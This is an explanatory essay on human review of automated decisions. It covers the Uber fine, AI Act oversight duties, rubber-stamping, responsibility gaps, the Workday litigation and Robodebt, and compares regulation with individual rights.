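The authority announced the latest fine on 21 August 2026 for incidents from 2018 to 2022, when Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. The software temporarily suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise fares or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Drivers with low ratings could lose access to their accounts temporarily or, the authority found, permanently.

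The CNIL reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The decisions significantly affected drivers because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn anything from the platform. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* also lists a breach of Article 13, which covers what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data.

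Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers challenge suspensions. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a person took part before Uber permanently removed drivers with low ratings.

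The length of the suspensions matters too. A driver who loses an hour's work might struggle to show a significant effect, while one who loses a week's income has a much stronger case. Even a brief suspension can be serious for someone who depends on each day's fares, so an average length would not be enough to decide whether the effect is significant.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one of several years and leaves out drivers suspended for suspected fraud. The authority based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover. The fine was almost 2% of worldwide turnover, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), while the GDPR allows up to 4% for this kind of breach. A penalty linked to turnover is meant to be large enough for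 a big company to notice, even when the company harmed few people.

Uber has appealed, and the appeal was still undecided in early November 2026. Reuters notes that companies often get such fines reduced or overturned after years of appeals. The Dutch authority accepts that Uber has since changed its practices. The drivers will not receive any of the fine, and PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

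If the fine survives, it will show that a regulator can punish a company for leaving people out of a decision, though the drivers waited six years for the ruling. It will be a weaker precedent against companies whose reviewer approves everything. Although Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports that the authority required human review to be effective and able to change the outcome, a court will find it easier to rule on a case with no reviewer than on one with a careless reviewer.

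In the earlier case that drivers brought with union support, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's use of staff to deactivate drivers accused of fraud. It concluded in 2023 that, on the evidence Uber had provided, the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, and it treated the decisions as automated.

### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

Article 22's ban does not apply to a decision if a human genuinely reviews it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of a high-risk system however the organisation makes its final decisions. It divides the work of oversight between the provider and the deployer.

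Article 14 covers design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its setting. Those people must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
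- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

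In the earlier credit example, the software company might design a screen with the main reasons for each score and a button to reject it. The bank would have to choose an employee who understands lending, teach her how the model fails, and allow her to use the button. Each would depend on the other, because the employee could do little about a bad score if the software company left out the button or the bank's managers punished staff for pressing it.

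These duties match much of what Sterz and colleagues think a reviewer needs, but the Act does less about motivation. It sets no minimum time per case, and a bank could meet its duty to appoint a trained reviewer while paying her by the number of files she closes. Inspectors could argue that she lacks "the necessary support", but they would have to establish what that phrase means.

The Act also does not generally require anyone to examine each decision. An employee who supervises thousands of scores and opens a few files may be enough, if that suits the risk. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Normally, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration and border control where it would be disproportionate. Two checks are safer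 than one if the reviewers work separately. If each independently misses 30% of false matches, both will miss 9%, compared with 30% if the second reviewer simply trusts the first.

These duties do not yet apply to credit scoring, hiring or the Act's other listed uses, so nobody knows whether they improve reviewers' decisions. The requirement to stay aware of automation bias looks the least promising, given Green's evidence on training.

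### British and Californian tests

The UK started with the EU's version of Article 22 but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling. The word "meaningful" makes it harder to argue that a signature is enough, but the Act doesn't specify how much thought or time the person must give the decision.

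The UK also made it easier to automate decisions openly. Mills & Reeve explain that organisations can now rely on their "legitimate interests", a broader ground than the EU's grounds of contract, law or consent. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them contest it, including through human review. Decisions based on sensitive data remain more restricted. Mills & Reeve caution that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal in the UK.

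The British approach moves human review from before the decision to after it, and offers it only to people who ask. Organisations then have less reason to invent a reviewer, since they can admit that the decision is automated and still act lawfully. But the American health insurance figures suggest that most people won't ask for a review.

California's privacy regulations contain the most specific test of human involvement. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in important matters such as work, lending and housing. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets all three conditions, the business must notify people, tell them on request how it used the technology, and usually let them opt out. In some cases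 it can offer an appeal to a human instead. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by January 2027.

Suppose software scores 200 job applicants, and a recruiter rejects the lowest 150 in ten minutes, or four seconds each. She understands the scores and has the authority to keep any applicant, but she opens no CVs.

| Law | Is she involved enough? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, because she considered only the score | The rejections are illegal unless an exception applies |
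| UK's 2025 Act | Probably not, because profiling produced nearly the whole decision | The employer may go ahead with safeguards, but faces stricter limits on sensitive data |
| California's privacy regulations | No, because she analysed no other relevant information | The employer must meet the duties on automated decisions |

California's test is the clearest because it covers what the reviewer does as well as what she is allowed to do. She might still pass it by opening each CV for a few seconds and claiming to have analysed it. In September 2026 California also passed a law on firing decisions made by AI alone. "Alone" raises the same difficulty as "solely", because an employer can have a person sign the dismissal.

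In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. The proposal would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. The existing Article 22 appears to have remained in force in early November 2026, when Mills & Reeve described it as the law.

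### Why organisations add a nominal reviewer

Any law that treats decisions differently when a human is involved gives organisations a reason to involve one only nominally. In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), the technology policy researcher Ben Wagner calls the result "quasi-automation", in which a person is formally part of the process but in practice only approves what the system has already determined.

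If a careful review takes ten minutes and staff cost €30 an hour, the benefits office spends €50,000 a year reviewing all 10,000 applications. Spending ten seconds to click through each one costs about €830. If the law accepts both as human involvement, the office gets no legal advantage from spending the extra €49,000 or so on careful review.

The employee's click can leave applicants worse off than open automation would. If the office relied on their consent to automate decisions, Article 22's safeguards would protect them. But the office can argue that the safeguards don't apply because its employee made the decision. If that argument succeeds, applicants get neither a real review nor the right to ask for one.

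In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) describe how organisations can use phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe to the public without disclosing what the person does or whether it helps. They coined the term "humanwashing" for this practice by analogy with "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is.

Wilson and colleagues trace part of the problem to the word "loop". In early research on remotely controlled machines, an operator received information from sensors and sent instructions back, forming a control loop. In everyday English, someone "kept in the loop" receives information but normally isn't expected to act. A caseworker who gets a copy of each refusal is in the loop in the everyday sense, but may have no control over the decision. Wilson and colleagues would prefer organisations to specify who takes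 part, what they see, when they can step in and whether stepping in makes any difference.

Wilson and colleagues write that the GDPR's right of access applies only to solely automated decisions, which is too sweeping. People can ask for a copy of their personal data whether or not a human made the decision, though they may lose the explanation of the system's logic when a human is involved. The paper is an argument about language and incentives, and it contains no data on how many organisations engage in humanwashing. Wilson and colleagues propose surveys and workplace observation to find out what people "in the loop" do.

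### How a regulator could detect rubber-stamping

Wagner suggests judging human involvement by practical matters such as reviewers' time, their qualifications, the information they can see and their authority to change the decision. A regulator could check most of these from an organisation's records. In the illustrative figures below, four caseworkers at the benefits office each reviewed 750 refusals, about 20% of which were wrong. The office also planted 20 realistic errors among each caseworker's files, without affecting real applicants.

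| Caseworker | Typical time per file | Overrides | Overrides that a manager reversed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 7 minutes | 75 | 4 | 9 |
| Carla | 7 minutes | 75 | 70 | 9 |
| David | 7 minutes | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Ana is rubber-stamping, because nobody can read a benefits file in eight seconds. Review times are most useful for ruling out a proper review, since a long time doesn't prove that one took place. David may have left each file open while he did something else, or he may have read it carefully without knowing what to look for. The planted errors show that his reviews achieve little in either case.

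Carla's times and overrides are identical to Ben's, so a regulator who looked only at those would think both had real influence. But her manager reversed 70 of her 75 overrides. She examines the files and has formal permission to disagree, yet she has almost no authority over the outcome. The regulator would need to check what happened after each override and whether her manager had good reasons. Job descriptions would not show the problem, because hers could be the same as Ben's.

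The override rate is harder to interpret than it looks. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. Whether agreement is suspicious depends on how many outputs are wrong. If a reviewer independently overrides a share r of cases, the chance of seeing no overrides in n cases is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

With 20% of refusals wrong, a reviewer who caught only one in 20 of the errors would override 1% of cases. The chance of no overrides in 750 cases would then be about 0.05%, so Ana's record of no overrides is strong evidence that she wasn't checking the refusals properly. But if only 0.1% of refusals were wrong and the reviewer caught half of them, the chance of no overrides would be about 69%, and a conscientious caseworker could easily have the same record as Ana.

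A fixed target for overrides would make matters worse. If the office had to override 5% of its 3,000 refusals, reviewers could meet the target by picking 150 at random. If 20% of the refusals were wrong, they would correct about 30 errors and overturn about 120 correct refusals. Regulators would do better to treat a very low override rate as a reason to re-examine a sample of decisions.

They also need the right records. The logs required by the AI Act may record what the system produced but not how long the reviewer spent or what else she read. But the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. If the benefits office claims that its caseworkers make the decisions, a regulator can ask for evidence, and a list of 3,000 confirmations would not be enough.

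## Who answers for a wrong decision

If a regulator proves that the benefits office's caseworkers approved the system's refusals without checking them, someone still has to answer for leaving people without money. The caseworkers confirmed the decisions, their manager set the pace, a software company built the system and the head of the office bought it, so each can blame the others.

The word "responsible" adds to the confusion because it has several meanings. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish role responsibility, the duties that come with a job, from causal responsibility, a person's actual influence on the outcome. A caseworker may have a duty to prevent wrongful refusals but almost no influence over them. Whether she deserves blame and whether anyone owes the applicant compensation are separate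 questions.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers usually hold that people are responsible for something only if they controlled it and could have known what they were doing. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there can be nobody who meets both conditions for what a learning machine does. The maker of an ordinary machine answers for its design, and the operator answers for how they use it. But a machine that keeps learning may behave in ways its maker couldn't foresee and its operator can't control.

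The philosopher Trystan Goetze applies the argument to loans in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog. If software refuses an applicant without anyone's approval, no person controlled that decision. If the model is too complicated to explain, nobody could have predicted the decision either. Blame is even harder to assign in large organisations, because dozens of people may each have contributed so little that it seems unfair to blame any of them.

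The argument is more convincing for a single decision than for the choice to use the system. The benefits office can't predict which applicants its system will wrongly refuse, but if tests show about 600 wrongful refusals a year, it knows roughly how much harm to expect. Its managers also control whether to switch the system on.

Goetze would fill the gap with a duty to take responsibility. Parents don't control everything their children do, but we expect them to apologise and clean up when a child breaks a neighbour's window. Likewise, developers and the organisations that use their systems should explain the decisions, apologise for mistakes, repair the damage and replace any system that nobody can explain. Goetze offers this duty as a complement to legal liability. That is sensible, because the duty does little for an applicant when the organisation denies that anything went wrong.

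### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person could barely control the system. She called this person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

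Designers often put people in this position without meaning to. Douer and Meyer point out that designers keep people in the loop to handle unexpected events, including some that no person in that role could handle. An organisation that adds a nominal reviewer to satisfy the law also gains someone to blame for wrong decisions.

The aftermath of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe partly fits Elish's description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They later charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had more control than the typical operator Elish describes, because she could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road instead of a television show. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the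 inattention that automation encourages. The company had recently cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, and its software didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

An office can put its staff in the same position without advanced technology. In the earlier example, a manager reversed 70 of the 75 overrides made by Carla, the caseworker. If one of those 70 applicants lost her home, the file would still show Carla as the reviewer. Researchers call her situation a responsibility–authority double bind, because she has the duty to prevent the harm but not the authority.

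### Meaningful human control

One proposal for preventing the gap, which came from debates about autonomous weapons, is to build only systems that stay under "meaningful human control". The term belongs to a moral theory about when people can fairly answer for what a system does, although it resembles the legal standard of meaningful human involvement. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for such control. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues try to turn these conditions into instructions for designers in *Meaningful human control* (2021).

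The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. A hiring system that tracked an employer's reasons, for example, would change an applicant's ranking if their ability to do the job changed, but not if only their accent did.

Under the second condition, tracing, at least one person who designs or uses the system must properly understand both how it works and what is morally at stake. An engineer who knows the model thoroughly but has never thought about discrimination would not meet this condition.

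Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a hypothetical employer that would struggle with both conditions. Applicants record video interviews, and software scores them by their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The developers trained it on interviews with current employees and those employees' performance reviews. Everyone who scores above a threshold advances automatically, and neither the applicants nor the employer receives an explanation. The employer wants a more diverse workforce, but the software may track how closely applicants resemble current employees. The employer itself couldn't meet the tracing condition because it doesn't know how the software arrives at a score.

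They suggest four properties that designers should aim for. First, designers should state explicitly the situations in which the system should operate, on moral as well as technical grounds. Second, a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, which would rule out blaming Carla. Third, people and software should have compatible representations of the task. Fourth, every action of the software should have a clear link to a person who is aware of their moral responsibility.

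Critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues themselves ask how designers should decide whose reasons count. An employer wants to fill a post cheaply, while an applicant wants someone to consider her properly, so a system that tracks one person's reasons may ignore the other's. The theory is more helpful on human review. Tracing requires one person with the right understanding, who could be a designer, so it doesn't require a reviewer to approve every output. Having a reviewer approve every output also isn't enough unless she or someone else understands the system.

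### Measuring a reviewer's influence

If responsibility should match control, it would help to know how much control a reviewer has. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure how much of the uncertainty about a reviewer's final action remains once the system's output is known:

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the reviewer's action and Y is the system's output. H is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

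H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For a choice between two actions, H is 0 if one of them is certain and 1 if they are equally likely. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about the action when we know the output. The score is 0 if the output completely determines the action, and 1 if the action has no connection with the output.

Suppose a system refuses half of all cases. A reviewer who always agrees with it also refuses half, so H(X) is 1. But the system's output completely determines her decision, so H(X|Y) is 0 and her score is 0.

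Another reviewer reverses 5% of the outputs at random. He still refuses half of the cases, so H(X) is again 1. Once we know the output, there is a 95% chance that he follows it and a 5% chance that he doesn't:

H(X|Y) = −0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29

The reviewer's score is therefore about 0.29, although he changes only one decision in 20. The score is higher than the share of decisions he changes because entropy rises steeply when a nearly certain outcome becomes slightly less certain.

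It also doesn't measure good judgement. Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions and 5% of them are wrong, divided equally between refusals and approvals.

| Reviewer (illustrative) | Responsibility score | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0 | 500 |
| Reverses 5% at random | 0.29 | 950 |
| Reverses exactly the 5% that are wrong | 0.29 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 5,000 |
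| Always does the opposite | 0 | 9,500 |

The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same score because they depart from the system's recommendations equally often. The coin-tosser has the most influence and does great harm with it. A reviewer who always does the opposite of what the system recommends scores 0 because its output still completely determines her action, but few people would excuse her for that reason.

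In their first experiment, Douer and Meyer asked 60 students to sort rectangles into long ones, representing defective factory goods, and short ones, representing intact goods. The two kinds overlapped in length, and the overlap was larger for half of the students, which made their task harder. Each student got advice from two systems, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%. The researchers compared the students' scores with what the model predicted for someone who made the best possible use of the advice.

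| Student's task | System's accuracy | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| Harder | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| Easier | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | 87% | 47% | 60% |

Students with the harder task should have left almost everything to the system, which was better at it. Instead, they overestimated their own ability and influenced the results so much that they did worse than if they had always followed the system. They judged their own influence fairly accurately, and rated the influence of another person in the same position similarly. The sessions were short and used simple shapes, so caseworkers may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to treat a higher score for human influence as a goal.

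The measure describes an average over many decisions, so a court can't use it to determine who caused one wrongful refusal. Douer and Meyer describe an older measure that applies to a single past outcome. It gives each person a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would have made that person's choice decisive. If a panel of three officials refuses a claim by two votes to one, each of the two who voted to refuse was decisive and scores 1. If the vote was unanimous, one other official would have had to vote differently for any one official's vote to be decisive, so each scores 1/2. This works for a panel, but a reviewer and a software system don't have equal votes, and the reviewer may depend on the system for everything she knows about the case.

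The entropy measure is most useful for comparing a reviewer's influence with her duties. If an office says its caseworkers make the real decisions but their score is 0.02, a regulator has the same reason to re-examine a sample of those decisions as when overrides are very rare.

### Liability in Europe

Someone who has lost money may care more about who will pay than about who deserves blame. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed making software developers strictly liable, so that they would pay for harm their products caused even if they had done nothing wrong. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does something similar for certain harms. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the old directive, from 1985.

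A claimant under the new directive has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

These rules would help a patient injured by a faulty dosing program, but they do much less for someone refused a loan. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. Its preamble says that financial loss alone, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability.

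| Harm from a wrong decision | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A triage system sends a seriously ill patient home, and her condition worsens | Yes, if a defect caused the injury |
| A lender refuses a loan, and the applicant pays more elsewhere | No |
| A hiring tool rejects applicants because of their age | No |
| A benefits system wrongly demands money, and the claimant develops clinical depression | Possibly, for the illness but not for the money |

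Liability under the directive also falls mainly on the company that made the product. A bank that merely uses a credit model wouldn't be liable under it, even if the bank chose a harmful cut-off.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law for cases like these, the AI Liability Directive. People would still have had to prove that a company was at fault, for example that a bank had ignored the instructions for its credit model. But courts could then have presumed that the fault caused the system's output, which is the hardest part for an outsider to prove. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal, which it withdrew later that year.

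People harmed by a decision can still sue under data protection law, discrimination law or their own country's general liability rules. The GDPR allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss, but only if somebody broke it. If a careless refusal complied with the GDPR, the applicant would have to rely on national law and prove the fault and its effect herself.

### Workday and the tools employers buy

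Mobley v. Workday is the leading American case on whether a software supplier can be liable for discrimination when its customers do the hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

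Workday argued that discrimination law didn't apply to it because it only sold software. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal law counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and Mobley had plausibly claimed that Workday's customers let its software reject applicants or move them forward, which is traditionally an employer's job. She found no reason in the law to treat software differently from a person who sorts CVs in an office. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the ruling distinguishes Workday's software from ordinary tools such as spreadsheets and email, because nobody delegates hiring to them.

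Lin used a hypothetical case to explain why suppliers should be liable. Suppose a supplier deliberately builds a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and doesn't tell the employers who use it. The employers don't know, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. If the supplier isn't liable either, nobody is. The law can close this responsibility gap by looking at the job someone has handed over instead of who or what performs it.

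The ruling only allowed the case to continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so no court has found that Workday's software discriminated or even that it rejected Mobley. The remaining claims mostly concern disparate impact. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that the applicants can win such claims by showing that the tools disadvantaged a protected group, without proving that anyone intended it.

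In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 the court also let claims under Californian law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law Workday is directly responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

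The applicants have had less success getting evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that another judge ruled in May 2026 that the applicants couldn't see Workday's bias-testing data. Lawyer-client confidentiality covered the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it. A company can therefore test its software for bias, tell the public it tests rigorously, and keep the results from the people who say it discriminated against them.

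The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports their argument that individual cases would be unrealistically expensive and complex. For example, if an expert analysis of the software cost $500,000 and each applicant had lost $5,000, no applicant would pay for it alone, but 15,000 applicants could share the cost for about $33 each.

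On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse the proposed classes and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says recruiters at each employer made all the decisions. The case concerns three features, which compare CVs with job postings, rate applications and search for past applicants, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the age group. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

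The last point could be damaging, because people can't blame a feature their employer never used. The argument about recruiters is weaker if they saw only the applicants the software ranked highest. Workday told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its customers keep full control of hiring and that it designs its tools around human oversight. That may be true, but whether it protects Workday should depend on what the people overseeing the tools did, which could differ between employers.

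Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) notes that if she breaks up the age group, its members could still bring individual cases, though probably few could afford to.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme left people without an answer for years, although its software did no calculation more complicated than division. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the inquiry.

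Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, had long compared the income people reported with their tax records. Staff chose the mismatches that looked most serious, about 20,000 a year, and could ask employers for payslips before deciding whether someone owed money. Under the Robodebt scheme, software selected the mismatches, sent the letters, which reached about 20,000 a week, and calculated the debts. Officers no longer examined a mismatch before a letter went out or obtained the missing records, so recipients had to find payslips that could be several years old.

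If they didn't, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year. But benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software averaged her income to A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year, so it calculated that she had failed to report A$13,000. An officer who looked at one payslip could have seen the mistake.

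Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging didn't fit the law, yet the scheme went ahead. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled in individual cases that an average didn't prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings without appealing, which avoided a binding ruling from a higher court, and kept sending the same demands to everyone else. It later gave staff a larger part in the process, but they worked under the volume targets described earlier. The government didn't stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, shortly before it conceded a Federal Court case.

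Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving demands for money, and from frontline staff who had warned their managers that the debts were wrong. The inquiry traced the decisions up to the officials and ministers who had designed and defended the scheme, so the frontline staff didn't become crumple zones. It found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. He rejected the finding.

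Few people faced serious consequences. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the public service code of conduct 97 times. Those still working for the government received penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions, but nobody lost their job. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

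The government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It refunded that money and cancelled the remaining debts. In 2021 the Federal Court also approved A$112 million in compensation for roughly 400,000 people, or less than A$300 each on average. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence of what officials had known about the scheme's legality, and the claimants used that evidence to reopen their case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million.

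## Comparing and combining the two mechanisms

The tribunal members who heard Robodebt appeals could cancel one person's debt but couldn't change the software. A regulator with the power to suspend the scheme could have stopped all the letters, but it would have needed evidence that the debts were wrong, and much of that evidence was in recipients' old payslips.

The table below treats reviewers and affected people separately, although both exercise human agency.

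| | Reviewers | Affected people | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before a decision takes effect, or soon after | Usually after the decision | Before launch through bans and tests, later through inspections and fines |
| What it can bring to light | Facts about one case, including some that the system lacks | Facts about the person's own life, and harm the office never recorded | Patterns across thousands of cases, and faults in the design |
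| How many decisions it reaches | As many as staff have time to open | The few that somebody contests | Every decision, if the organisation obeys |
| Who does the work | The organisation's staff | The affected person, usually unpaid | Providers, deployers and public authorities |
| What gives it legitimacy | Somebody has considered the case | The person has had a say | Elected lawmakers made the rule, and it applies to everyone |
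| How it fails | Rubber-stamping, prejudice, fatigue | Silence, because people don't know about the decision or can't afford to fight it | Delay, evasion, weak enforcement, paperwork that changes nothing |

An organisation can shift the work of catching errors from its staff to the people affected by its decisions. At ten minutes a file, the benefits office needs about 1,670 hours a year to review all 10,000 applications. If it dropped its reviewers and all 600 people it wrongly refused spent five hours each on an appeal, the appeals would take 3,000 hours of their own time, and the office's budget would show only the saving in staff time.

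### Three reasons to control automated decisions

Which mechanism should come first depends partly on what people want from it. Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, sorts concerns about automated decisions into three groups. Instrumental concerns are about bad results, such as error and bias. Justificatory concerns are about whether a decision rests on legitimate reasons. Dignitary concerns are about respect for people and their autonomy.

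Suppose the benefits office refuses a claimant because she has had four addresses in two years, and people who move often have turned out to be ineligible more often than others. If she is eligible, the refusal is an error, which is an instrumental problem. If she is ineligible for some other reason, the result is right, but the number of addresses still isn't a lawful ground for refusal. In either case, the office has treated her as a typical frequent mover without asking why she moved.

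A more accurate system would help with the first problem but might not affect the other two. Kaminski concludes that no single approach can deal with all three.

### The case for putting regulation first

Regulation is better suited than human agency to be the main tool against error and bias. It can prevent a wrongful refusal instead of correcting it months later, it protects people who would never complain, and it puts most of the work on the organisations that chose to use the system.

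Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made an influential version of this case in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), which Kaminski reviewed for the legal scholarship site Jotwell. They feared that a right to an explanation would create a "transparency fallacy", a false sense of individual control over complex and far-reaching systems. They preferred the parts of the GDPR that shape a system from the start, such as impact assessments, codes of conduct, certification and the duty to design for data protection.

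Individual choice is also weak because a model can score someone using other people's data. Luminate's *The Data Delusion* calls one person's refusal of consent effectively meaningless in the era of machine learning. For example, a lender may have learned from 100,000 customers that people in a certain district tend to repay late. An applicant who lives there gets a lower score even if she has never shared any data, and keeping her records private wouldn't change the pattern.

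The main weakness of this case is that regulators usually try to reduce risk to an acceptable level, which leaves some people exposed to the remaining risk. Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, points out that we choose to take risks but try to avoid harms, and that the emerging risk regulation for AI is light-touch. The benefits office might meet every legal duty and still make 600 errors a year. Lawmakers could set stricter limits or ban the system, but unless they banned it, some people would still need a way to reopen their cases.

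### The case for putting people first

Human agency is the better mechanism when the right decision depends on something nobody thought to write down. A speed camera records that a car was going too fast, but a police officer who stops the car can find out that the driver is on the way to hospital (an example from *Binary Governance*) and decide that this matters. Similarly, the child protection teams did well because they could weigh a new allegation that was missing from their algorithm's data.

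People can also act before the authorities do. French drivers asked Uber for their data without waiting for a regulator, and their complaint eventually gave several regulators a reason to take an interest. Another argument for human agency is legitimacy. A claimant who hears the reasons for a refusal and can answer them has taken some part in the decision, but she takes no part when a company satisfies an inspector by passing a bias test.

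But people use this power unequally. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the hypothetical example of appeals against students' grades. If most appeals come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks, and some of these parents persuade a fallible human to raise the mark, appeals increase the number of wrong grades.

The same could happen at the benefits office. In the earlier example, 48 people won appeals against wrongful refusals. Suppose 240 of the 2,400 people whom the office rightly refused also appeal, and the panel wrongly pays a quarter of them. Appeals correct 48 errors and add 60, so the total number of errors rises from 1,000 to 1,012. The appeals may still be worth having, because leaving an eligible person without money is usually worse than paying someone who doesn't qualify, but they can't be the office's main way of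 reducing errors. Psyche's remedy is a systemic right of appeal, which would let people challenge the performance of the whole tool, including whether its design made a high error rate likely.

### Why Kaminski wants both

Kaminski proposes a "binary" approach that gives individuals due process rights, such as the chance to hear reasons and respond, and also regulates the system as a whole. The rights come from law, but they count as human agency here because the affected person has to exercise them. In her view, only individual rights can fully answer the concerns about dignity and justification, while problems such as bias across thousands of decisions need systemic rules.

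She expects public authorities and companies to work out the details of much of the systemic part together. She thinks this arrangement will fail without some accountability to the public and to affected people, because of the risk of regulatory capture. Her main criticism of Edwards and Veale is related. She thinks they dismissed individual transparency too quickly, because the system of assessments and codes they prefer needs outsiders who can see what is going on.

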